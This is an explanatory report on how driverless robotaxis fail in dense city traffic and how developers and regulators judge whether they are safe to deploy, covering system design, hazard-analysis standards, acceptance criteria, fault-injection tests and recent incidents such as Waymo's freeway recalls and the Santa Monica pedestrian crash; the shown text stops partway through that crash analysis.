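# Automated Cars in Dense Traffic: How They Fail and How to Judge Whether They Are Safe to Deploy

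## How an automated car drives, and what dense traffic demands of it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of a car's driving while the system is on, with no human watching the road. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail by phone. Robotaxis now operate in the centers of large cities, where other road users leave them little room. They sometimes behave there in ways their designers did not intend, yet the companies that build them must show that they are safe enough for public roads.

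Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest American service. By November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and claimed over half a million trips a week (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*). The claim is plausible because state figures show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's fleet passed 4,000 cars that month (RTTNews, 2026, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*). Tesla offers driverless rides in several Texas and Florida cities but has far less experience, with about one million unsupervised miles in September against Waymo's 200 million (TechRadar,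 *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*). Amazon's Zoox won federal permission in August to charge for rides in Las Vegas in a car without a steering wheel (L.A. Times, 2026, *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*). In China, Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of the year for its Apollo Go service, and its rival Pony.ai had 2,768 cars at the end of September (wallstreet-online, *75 % mehr Umsatz*).

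Rider-only miles are those that cars drive on public roads with no human driver aboard. Researchers compare the crash rate over these miles with a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers, though interpreting the comparison takes care. Because the worst crashes are rare, developers also replay scenarios, which are defined traffic situations, such as a car cutting in, whose speeds and distances they can vary. A safety case is a company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a defect is found after launch, the formal remedy in the United States is a recall, which the company reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For an ADS, a recall usually means a software update.

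### One cut-in, stage by stage

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 31 miles an hour) on a city street when a car travelling at 12 metres per second cuts in from the next lane, 8 metres ahead. Developers conventionally build an ADS as a chain of separate programs, known as a modular design. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the chain into five stages.

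The robotaxi first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, including the other car's brake lights and turn signal. Lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser pulses off surfaces, gives the other car's shape and position in three dimensions. Radar measures that car's speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Satellite positioning and motion sensors locate the robotaxi, and Waymo also uses a detailed stored map.

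Perception turns these pixels and laser points into a list of objects. The car that cut in becomes a box with a position, a size, a speed and the label "car". Prediction takes the list and estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. The car that cut in might settle into the lane at a steady speed or brake for the queue in front of it. The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the robotaxi's path and speed, uses those predictions to produce a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for it to follow. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

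All of this has to happen fast. If the other car brakes at once, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 18 metres to stop, so the robotaxi has 8 + 18 = 26 metres to work with. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the robotaxi needs a little over 16 metres to stop. That leaves 9.7 metres, which it covers in 0.7 seconds at 14 metres per second, and the whole chain from camera to brake has to fit into that time. If the robotaxi brakes no harder than the car in front, the allowance falls to 0.1 seconds. Early prediction therefore helps a great deal. If the software detects the other car drifting towards the lane line a second before it crosses, the planner can start to open the gap.

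Errors pass down the same chain. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and may cause a collision, even if every later stage works properly. Information is also lost along the way. When perception reduces a car to a labelled box, the prediction stage cannot use details such as front wheels already turned towards the lane or a driver looking over one shoulder.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

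An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 network with a single hidden layer of 29 units, which steered using a tiny camera image and a laser range reading. Engineers now train such networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, they adjust the network until its driving matches recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, they train it by trial and error, largely in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions.

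Developers had good reason to move this way. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. In the same article, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, grants that modular code was much easier to debug. But his team found human values very hard to write into that code, and Tesla scrapped it.

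The two camps are more alike than their marketing suggests. Strictly, "end-to-end" describes a way of training in which error signals run back through the entire network, and engineers can train a network with distinct modules this way, as Waymo does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast module that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) that interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

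With learned parts, engineers can no longer predict the car's behaviour from its design alone. A hand-written rule for cut-ins has a condition and a response, so a reviewer can ask in advance what happens when it conflicts with another rule. A trained network consists of a great many numerical weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to a rule that a person could state. Engineers have to test how it responds to scenes unlike its training examples, and no collection of recordings covers every scene. In a modular pipeline, engineers can pinpoint the module at fault, as *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes, but they lose that ability with a single network. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, connects this loss with trouble in debugging, verification and safety guarantees.

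Waymo makes the same argument against its rivals. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. He is arguing for his own company's product. Waymo's record in 2026 suggests that readable intermediate steps help less than one might hope. In the spring its cars drove into closed construction lanes on freeways. According to the company's recall filing, which Freedom Bunker quotes, the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. A path between two traffic cones is physically possible, so a checking layer can enforce a lane closure only if an earlier part of the system has registered it. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On November 5 three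 of its cars entered another closure, on US Route 101 south of San Francisco.

### Levels, limits and fallbacks

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 in J3016. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but a human must watch the road at either level. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system drives and handles its own failures within stated limits. A Level 5 system would do so wherever a human can drive.

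The levels describe who is responsible, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car might handle the cut-in identically for years, but if the software missed it, only the Level 2 car would have a person aboard whose job is to catch the miss. Waymo argues that steady improvement does not turn a driver-assistance system into a Level 4 system, because human supervisors unconsciously smooth over the situations that would expose its weaknesses. Tesla, whose driverless service began with the Model Y, an ordinary production car, is the obvious test of that claim, but its rider-only mileage is still too small to settle the question.

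The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the stated set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers mean it to drive. Companies define the ODD, and regulators can narrow it. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, and the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Freeways are easy to exclude because they stay in one place, but roadworks and floodwater can appear overnight on a street inside the ODD, and the software has to detect that conditions have changed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

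When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Typically the car slows, pulls over to the kerb if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this assumes the surrounding traffic will adapt to a stationary vehicle. The car can also contact remote assistance staff, who answer its queries or suggest a path but do not steer, so the ADS keeps control. Their answers take time to arrive, and the delay matters much more when the car is in front of an ambulance than when it is in a quiet side street.

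### What dense traffic changes

Traffic is dense when other road users are so close that the car cannot maintain the gaps it would keep on an open road. A two-second gap at 14 metres per second is 28 metres of clear road, and in a busy city another road user would move into it. If the car dropped back to restore the gap, someone else would fill it again. To make progress, the car has to accept gaps that leave little time for error.

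When gaps are short, each car's braking also affects the cars behind it. A line of cars has string stability if a slowdown shrinks as it passes back along the line. Without it, light braking at the front can become a full stop several cars back. Phantom braking, or braking for a hazard that is not there, does little harm on an empty road but can cause a rear-end collision in a tight queue.

Parked vans and stopped buses hide pedestrians until they step out. Dolgov used the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car to explain why Waymo wants a fast perception module. "Milliseconds really matter," he told Understanding AI. The planner also has to slow down for people the sensors have not yet detected. Developers decide in advance, through the planner's rules or training rewards, how to trade off speed against the possibility that someone is there.

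Written rules set the right of way, but at a crowded merge or a blocked junction drivers often settle who goes first by edging forward, making eye contact or waving someone through. A robotaxi can edge forward, but it can't make eye contact, and its software may fail to interpret a wave.

Dense streets often have nowhere to pull over, so an automated car may have to stop in a live lane to reach a minimal risk condition. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood of narrow streets, and blocked the road. Tandon and colleagues include this incident among their cases.

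Finally, people can suspend the normal rules. A police officer may wave cars through a red light or send them down the wrong side of the road, and a crowd leaving a fireworks show may fill the street. On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to pass them, and officers had to block it with their cruisers. The same problem arises on city streets, where the car must recognise when a person overrides the signs, the signals and its stored map.

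### Three kinds of unexpected behaviour

Unexpected behaviour is an action, or a failure to act, that the designers did not intend or that other road users could not reasonably foresee. It comes in three kinds with different causes.

- A malfunction, where some part of the car does not do what its designers specified. In 2022 San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was travelling at night with its headlights off.
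- A design that works as built in a situation it does not suit. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over, as their safety response required, and came to rest in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- A correct action that surprises other drivers. A robotaxi brakes hard for a child stepping out between parked cars, and the driver behind, who cannot see the child, runs into it.

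With learned software, many failures occur without any part breaking. A network can mistake a row of cones for roadside clutter while its hardware and code work normally. An engineer who checks the parts for faults will find none, and has to look for the situation missing from the network's training.

The three kinds can look identical to a bystander. Tandon and colleagues cite witnesses at a 2024 California hearing who complained that driverless cars "stop suddenly". Such a stop may come from a faulty sensor, a fallback that the designers never considered in a crowded lane, or a hazard that the witness missed. A faulty sensor needs repair, and an unsuitable fallback calls for a change to the design or the ODD. If there was a real hazard, the developers might have the car brake earlier and more gently to give the driver behind more warning, but they cannot always do so without increasing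 the stopping distance. Telling these cases apart usually requires the car's recordings, which belong to the company.

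## Setting the conditions, the hazards and the pass mark

To prevent such behaviour, developers first write down where and when the car may drive, what could go wrong there, and how much risk they will accept. They have to set the pass mark before testing, because a company that sets it afterwards can choose one the car has already met. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) report in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation.

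### Writing the operational design domain

Drawing on SAE's J3016, *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that an ODD can limit the time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic features, as well as roads, speeds and weather. Maps and hours are easy to state, but traffic conditions, which matter most in a city centre, are harder. Standards such as the British PAS 1883 offer shared vocabularies, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) goes further by writing the ODD in a configuration language so that a program can check it.

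A limit on heavy traffic works better if it combines density with speed, for example by allowing 60 cars per kilometre of lane only below 6 metres per second. The car can measure both with its own sensors, but it could not tell when a condition such as "not in heavy traffic" applied. At 14 metres per second with two-second gaps, each car takes up 28 metres of gap and about 4.5 metres of its own length, so a kilometre of lane holds about 31 cars. At 60 cars per kilometre, the average gap shrinks to 12 metres, which is 0.9 seconds at 14 metres per second but a comfortable two seconds at 6. A density limit on its own would therefore exclude a harmless slow queue.

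The entry for crowds might likewise set a maximum number of people standing in the roadway near the car's path, not counting those on a marked crossing. Planned events can go into a calendar, so that dispatchers keep cars away before a fireworks show ends, for example. A crowd on another street can also cause trouble. The robotaxis that blocked North Beach in 2023 had reportedly lost contact with their operator because a concert elsewhere overloaded the phone network, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) by Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor. An ODD for a city with large events should therefore state the quality of data link the car needs.

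"Failed signals" can mean signals that are dark, flashing, or stuck on red for ten minutes, and each calls for a different response. American drivers generally treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and an ADS can do the same at one junction. But when a power cut darkens a hundred junctions, every car in the area has to negotiate its way through every crossing. The ODD might therefore permit a single failure and exclude a widespread one.

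Developers cannot exclude police direction from the conditions a car will meet, because officers may appear on any street at any hour, so they have to list it as something the car must handle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft safety principles, on which the British government opened a consultation in June. They include detecting and responding safely to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials. This is difficult. Koopman and Widen give the example of software trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing, which might then not recognise a worker directing traffic as a worker, or even as a person.

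A pilot decides whether the weather is fit for the aircraft, but a robotaxi has no pilot to enforce its limits, so Koopman and Widen argue that the definition of safety should include enforcing them. The car must not start a trip that would take it outside the ODD, and it must respond acceptably if a downpour arrives despite a sunny forecast. For each entry, the developers therefore need a measurable limit, a way for the car to detect that it has crossed the limit, and a planned response.

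A narrow ODD also gives developers time to check their risk estimates. Favarò and colleagues describe adding conditions such as denser fog gradually, releasing software to part of the fleet first, and capping the miles allowed in each city. If developers expect one serious crash per 5 million miles in a new condition but fear the true rate is twice as high, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes at 0.2 even at the higher rate. But a narrow ODD makes the service less useful, because a robotaxi that avoids every busy hour is unavailable when most people want a ride.

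### Finding the hazards

The car industry has worked on malfunctions longer than on other hazards. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard for severity (how badly it could injure someone), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (whether anyone could still prevent the harm). They combine the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which determines how rigorous the design and testing must be. Hazards with low ratings get no level and need only ordinary quality management.

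If a fault makes a car brake hard for no reason in a city queue, an engineer might rate its severity 2 out of 3 and its exposure 4 out of 4, since someone is nearly always close behind. In an ordinary car the driver can override the brakes, so controllability might be 2 out of 3, and the standard's table gives level B. Without a driver, controllability becomes 3 and the same fault rises to level C. Koopman and Widen regard controllability as a doubtful measure for uncrewed cars. They also note that the whole method assumes that a system which perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe.

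Many robotaxi failures don't fit that assumption. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a component that needs only quality management under ISO 26262 can still contribute to a hazard when nothing has failed. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers these cases. The cause may be a gap in the specification, because nobody thought of the situation, or a limit on what the sensors and software can do. The hazard appears when a triggering condition, such as a van that hides the end of a queue, exposes the weakness.

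Engineers using ISO 21448 classify scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, and they want as many as possible to be known and safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves between these categories. When a simulation generates a layout that makes the navigation software breach a safety boundary, an unknown unsafe scenario becomes a known unsafe one. Engineers can then design a mitigation, rerun the layout and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard also requires evidence that the risk from undiscovered scenarios meets the acceptance criterion, followed by monitoring once the cars are in service.

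Evidence about scenarios that nobody has found is hard to produce, and Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can always produce enough of it before launch. They are concerned about a "heavy tail", a very large number of hazards that are each very rare. If there were 10,000 such hazards and a car met each one once per 100 million miles, together they would cause a dangerous event every 10,000 miles. In 10 million test miles the developers would find about 950 of them, and fixing every one would lengthen the interval only to about 11,000 miles. If just ten hazards had produced the same total, the test cars would have met each about a hundred times, and the developers could have removed nearly all the danger. A test fleet's early crash rate would be the same in both cases, but new incidents would repeat old ones far more often if there were only ten hazards, so developers should track how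 often they discover something new. Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo reviews how often it discovers new high-injury scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to parts built with AI. The training data is part of a learned component's specification, so engineers have to set requirements for the data as well as the code. To cover Koopman and Widen's worker in yellow, for example, they would require the data to include enough people in unusual clothing, directing traffic, in varied light. ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends scenario-based testing and synthetic data.

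Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, object that all three standards look at the vehicle and neglect its effect on surrounding traffic, such as a rear-end crash that follows a justified hard stop. The objection is slightly overstated, because ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, and a diligent team could include the rear-end crash. But a team that examines sensors and software one part at a time may not think of it.

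System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the other end. Its premise, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes from the method's handbook, is that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components none of which has failed. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a set of control loops, list the unsafe control actions, and then work out how each could come about. A control action, such as a command to brake, can be unsafe in four ways:

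- the controller gives it when it should not;
- the controller fails to give it;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

For braking, *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives an abrupt command, a missing command and a late one as examples of the first three. The method can also be used with the older standards, and *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links it to a hazard and risk analysis for a car at a T-junction. It is harder to apply to end-to-end designs that lack a separate planner. *UniSTPA* (2025), a framework for such systems, notes that earlier studies mostly examined individual modules of conventional systems.

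### A junction with a blocked exit

A robotaxi has a green light at a junction 18 metres across, but traffic on the far side has backed up almost to the junction's edge. The losses to prevent are an injury and a delay to an emergency vehicle. The hazard is a robotaxi stopped inside the junction when other traffic has the right of way, and the control action is the planner's command to enter. The table shows the four ways this command can be unsafe, with illustrative figures.

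| Unsafe action | Triggering conditions | Harm | Safety requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner commands entry when the exit has no room | A van hides the end of the queue, or another car takes the last space | A crossing vehicle hits the robotaxi, or an ambulance cannot get past | Enter only if at least 6 metres beyond the junction will be free on arrival | Replay the crossing with queues that stop at different moments, with and without the van |
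| Planner withholds entry when the exit has room | The software waits for more certainty than dense traffic allows | Drivers behind swing into the oncoming lane to get past | Enter within 3 seconds once there is room and the signal permits | Simulate a slow but moving queue and record the waiting time |
| Planner commands entry too late | The exit clears just before the signal changes | Cross traffic sets off while the robotaxi is in its path | Enter only if the car can clear the junction before cross traffic gets a green light | Vary the green time left from 0 to 15 seconds |
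| Planner ends the crossing too soon | A false detection or a fault triggers the fallback halfway across | The robotaxi comes to rest inside the junction | If the path ahead is free, leave the junction before stopping | Inject the fault at different points of the crossing on a closed track |

The 6 metres allow for a 5-metre car and a 1-metre gap to the vehicle in front. The requirement refers to the space on arrival because a car that accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared and brakes at 2 needs about 7.3 seconds to travel the 23 metres that bring its rear bumper clear. In that time, a driver turning out of the side street can fill the space.

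Each standard covers a different cause of the unsafe command in the first row. A failed radar that reports an empty exit falls under ISO 26262. A working radar whose view the van blocks falls under ISO 21448. If the prediction network learned mostly from free-flowing junctions, and so predicts that every queue will move off, the data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 address the problem. All three causes lead to the same unsafe command, so it makes sense to start with the command and then look for causes.

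The definition of harm is less settled. ISO 26262 counts only physical injury to people, so it excludes a robotaxi that only delays a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis, none definitively shown to have hurt anyone. Koopman and Widen still treat them as safety failures because they delayed responders and took up their attention, and would expand the definition of loss to include such burdens on society. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, prefer to define harm as damage to things people value, including mobility. Under either definition, a safety analysis would include a robotaxi blocking a junction.

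The first two requirements conflict. If the developers require near certainty that the exit will be free, the car waits through one green light after another. If they require less, it sometimes gets stuck in the middle of the junction. If the prediction that the exit will be free is right 99.5 per cent of the time and each car meets 40 such junctions a day, a fleet of 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's, would block a junction 800 times a day. Hazard analysis cannot determine whether that is acceptable.

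### How safe is safe enough

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) concludes that zero risk is not feasible and that regulators must define an acceptable level of risk by more than a death rate. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes "global" criteria, which set a pass mark for the fleet's overall record, from "scenario-based" criteria, which set one for particular situations. Much of the argument over rival definitions of acceptable risk depends on this distinction.

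Engineers most often use "absence of unreasonable risk" as the pass mark. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context. One objection is that this leaves the decision to whoever interprets those concepts, in practice the manufacturer. Several respondents to a British call for evidence, which the Department for Transport summarised in 2026, found the phrase too vague to apply. Waymo makes it more specific by breaking it into twelve criteria, including collision avoidance in staged conflicts, predicted crash rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and compliance with traffic law. A committee of senior staff reviews the results and a safety board decides. The procedure is serious, but Favarò and colleagues concede that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one figure. They also leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders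 can't tell what results would stop a launch.

A simpler pass mark requires the fleet to crash less than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this positive risk balance and notes that people usually state it as a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. This measures the outcome that matters most, but an average doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. If human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, for example, the fleet might kill 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50, but the fleet would kill 20 more pedestrians, who get no benefit from the ride.

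Developers can make the cars slow down near pedestrians, give up a little of the gain for occupants, and try again. Refusing this fleet would mean 50 more deaths a year, which would be a strong argument for judging it by the average alone if the choice were all or nothing, but it rarely is. A sensible pass mark therefore also sets a limit for each group. The British draft does this in words rather than numbers, by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, and Waymo reviews interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately.

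An average crash rate can also hide errors that software repeats. Human mistakes vary from driver to driver, but a respondent to the British call for evidence pointed out that automated cars might be consistently wrong in the same scenario. In 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. One such event barely changes a crash rate, yet every car with that software would be liable to do the same. A single update can correct the whole fleet, but only once the company knows about the fault. Before launch there is no fleet record to average, so a claim of positive risk balance is a prediction.

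Britain has chosen a different comparison, the careful and competent human driver, and the draft UN regulation on automated driving uses much the same one. This standard is stricter than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Department for Transport declined to set a numerical threshold, partly because early British deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results. It instead defines the standard by behaviours that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition, under which the car must drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. Waymo measures collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict.

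Some respondents said this mark was too low for machines that never tire and can see in several directions at once. Others said it had no fixed meaning, since the courts have never settled an absolute standard for careless driving. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard either, and that waiting for one would delay cars that could prevent crashes. A more troubling problem is that careful humans are a poor guide to how machines fail. A robotaxi once ran into the back half of an articulated bus because its tracking software had followed only the front half. Few driving examiners would think to test for that, so tests based on the hazard analysis are needed as well as tests modelled on human competence.

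The fleet that blocks 800 junctions a day could pass one mark and fail another. It might injure fewer people than human drivers do, and so pass when compared with the average driver. It would fall short of a careful driver, who waits at the line when the exit is full, as Britain's Highway Code requires at box junctions. But careful drivers sometimes misjudge a queue, and crash statistics do not record how often. If the mark is absence of unreasonable risk, the result depends on the company's own limits. Waymo has a criterion for "impeded progress" that compares improper stops and delays to other vehicles with target rates, but it does not publish those rates. Regulators have not set a rate. In May 2026 they were still revising the guidance on what counts as unreasonable disruption to traffic under the draft UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

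## Checking how the software reads a scene and sets its priorities

A robotaxi may block a junction because its software missed the end of the queue. It may also detect the queue correctly and enter anyway because the planner gives too much weight to making progress. The first problem requires better perception or prediction, and the second requires a change in how the planner ranks its goals. If the company fixes the wrong problem, the failure will happen again.

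### How software misreads a crowded street

The perception software must group the pixels and laser points that belong to the same object, which is harder when objects are close together. It can put two people walking shoulder to shoulder in one box, and then it has no separate track for the one who steps off the kerb.

The software can also detect things that are not there. Detectors give each object a confidence score, and developers choose the threshold above which the planner must react. If the threshold is low, reflections and exhaust steam can pass it, and the car brakes for them. Raising the threshold reduces this phantom braking but causes the software to miss more real pedestrians.

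Developers can ease this trade-off by having the planner react only to objects detected in two successive frames. Suppose a detector runs at 10 frames a second and reports a false obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, or 3.6 times an hour. If the errors are independent, requiring two frames cuts phantom braking to about one event in 2,800 hours. But a reflection that causes an error in one frame tends to cause one in the next. If a tenth of the false obstacles last at least two frames, the car still brakes for nothing about once every three hours. Waiting for the second frame also delays every reaction to a real pedestrian by a tenth of a second, in which a car moving at 14 metres per second travels 1.4 metres.

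Tracking software links detections across frames, so that a moving car has one identity and a speed. When no detection matches a track for a while, the software drops the track. In dense traffic, where buses and vans keep passing in front of the sensors, it can drop the tracks of people who are still there.

The software can lose an instruction the same way. In May 2026 a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car set off without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that the software had not kept the stop command in force while the officer was out of view, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway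 lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knows of no other collision with this cause and finished updating the fleet on November 6. The software needs a specific rule for when a stop command ends, and losing sight of the officer should not be enough to end it.

Prediction can fail even when the software has located every object correctly. Waymo issued its first recall in 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while another vehicle was towing it. Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* reports that the company attributed the crashes to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the vehicle towing it. A towed truck can point one way and travel another, so software that relies on where a vehicle points can predict the wrong path.

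Dense traffic is also harder to predict because other drivers react to the robotaxi. The driver in the next lane may cut in if the robotaxi leaves a gap and stay put if it doesn't. Developers therefore have the software predict several possible outcomes and give each a probability. If the software planned only for the most likely outcome, and each neighbouring driver had a 10 per cent chance of cutting in, a robotaxi that passed 200 of them a day would meet about 20 cut-ins it hadn't planned for.

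### Injecting the errors on purpose

Engineers can find out which of these errors lead to crashes by inserting them deliberately, a technique called fault injection. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) inserted errors at the point where the planner receives its list of objects, regardless of which sensor or network might have caused them.

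In their simulator, an automated car crossed a one-way street at a junction without signals while five vehicles with the right of way approached at up to 54 kilometres per hour. A simple planner predicted when the junction would be empty and adjusted throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of the nearest gap it could reach. The team ran 8,695 crossings with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 in which the software could add one of six errors.

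| Injected error | What the planner received | Crash odds (normal runs = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | No record of one crossing car | 5.2 |
| Blind region | Nothing from a strip 40 to 60 degrees wide on the left | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| Phantom vehicle | An extra car that did not exist | 2.2 |
| Delay | Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 |
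| Distance drift | Every car's distance wrong by the same random proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

Normal runs ended in a crash about 1 per cent of the time. At a rate this low, an odds ratio of 5.2 means a crash was roughly five times as likely.

Individual errors had effects that differed widely from the averages. Information 0.29 seconds old made no measurable difference, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while leftward rotations had no significant effect, probably because of the direction the traffic came from. A team that tested only leftward rotations would have wrongly concluded that a misaligned camera is harmless. Errors about the third crossing car cut the odds to a quarter of normal.

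The table also understates how dangerous an error is when it occurs. The team set the probability of each error at between 1 and 50 per cent. In half of the test conditions, the software made one random draw at the start of the run to decide whether the error would last throughout or never appear. The error appeared in an average of only 18 per cent of those runs, yet the crash odds across all of them, with or without the error, were 3.9 times normal. For the odds to be that high, about one in five or six of the runs with an error must have ended in a crash.

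The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's other measure, the distance to the nearest vehicle. It averaged 8.62 metres in normal runs and 1.73 metres less in the group just described. If only 18 per cent of the runs in that group had an error, those runs would have had to come about 9.5 metres closer on average, which is impossible from 8.62 metres. Something besides the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The crash odds look sounder, since at error probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent they did not differ significantly from those in normal runs.

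Phantom vehicles doubled the odds of a collision even though the simulation had no car following the robotaxi, and so left out the rear-end collisions that usually make phantom braking dangerous. The planner probably changed its timing to avoid the phantom and hit a real car as a result. These multiples can't be assumed to hold for a commercial robotaxi, which has a far more elaborate planner, but a company can run the same experiment on its own software.

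### Hidden pedestrians and the choice of speed

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is a preliminary account of the crash based on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round to its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight, after she had crossed most of the car's width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

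Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) argues that the car did better than a person would have. The car braked to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, while the company's model of a fully attentive human driver predicts an impact at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the car and the human brake equally hard, the human would have to start braking 0.3 seconds later to produce this difference in speed, which is a believable advantage for software.

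But the comparison assumes both drivers start at 17 miles an hour. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious before the girl appeared. The *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the investigation mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked too, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue.

A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking rate. If a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 3.8 + 4.1 = 7.9 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour (7.6 metres per second) and about 3.7 metres from 10 miles an hour.

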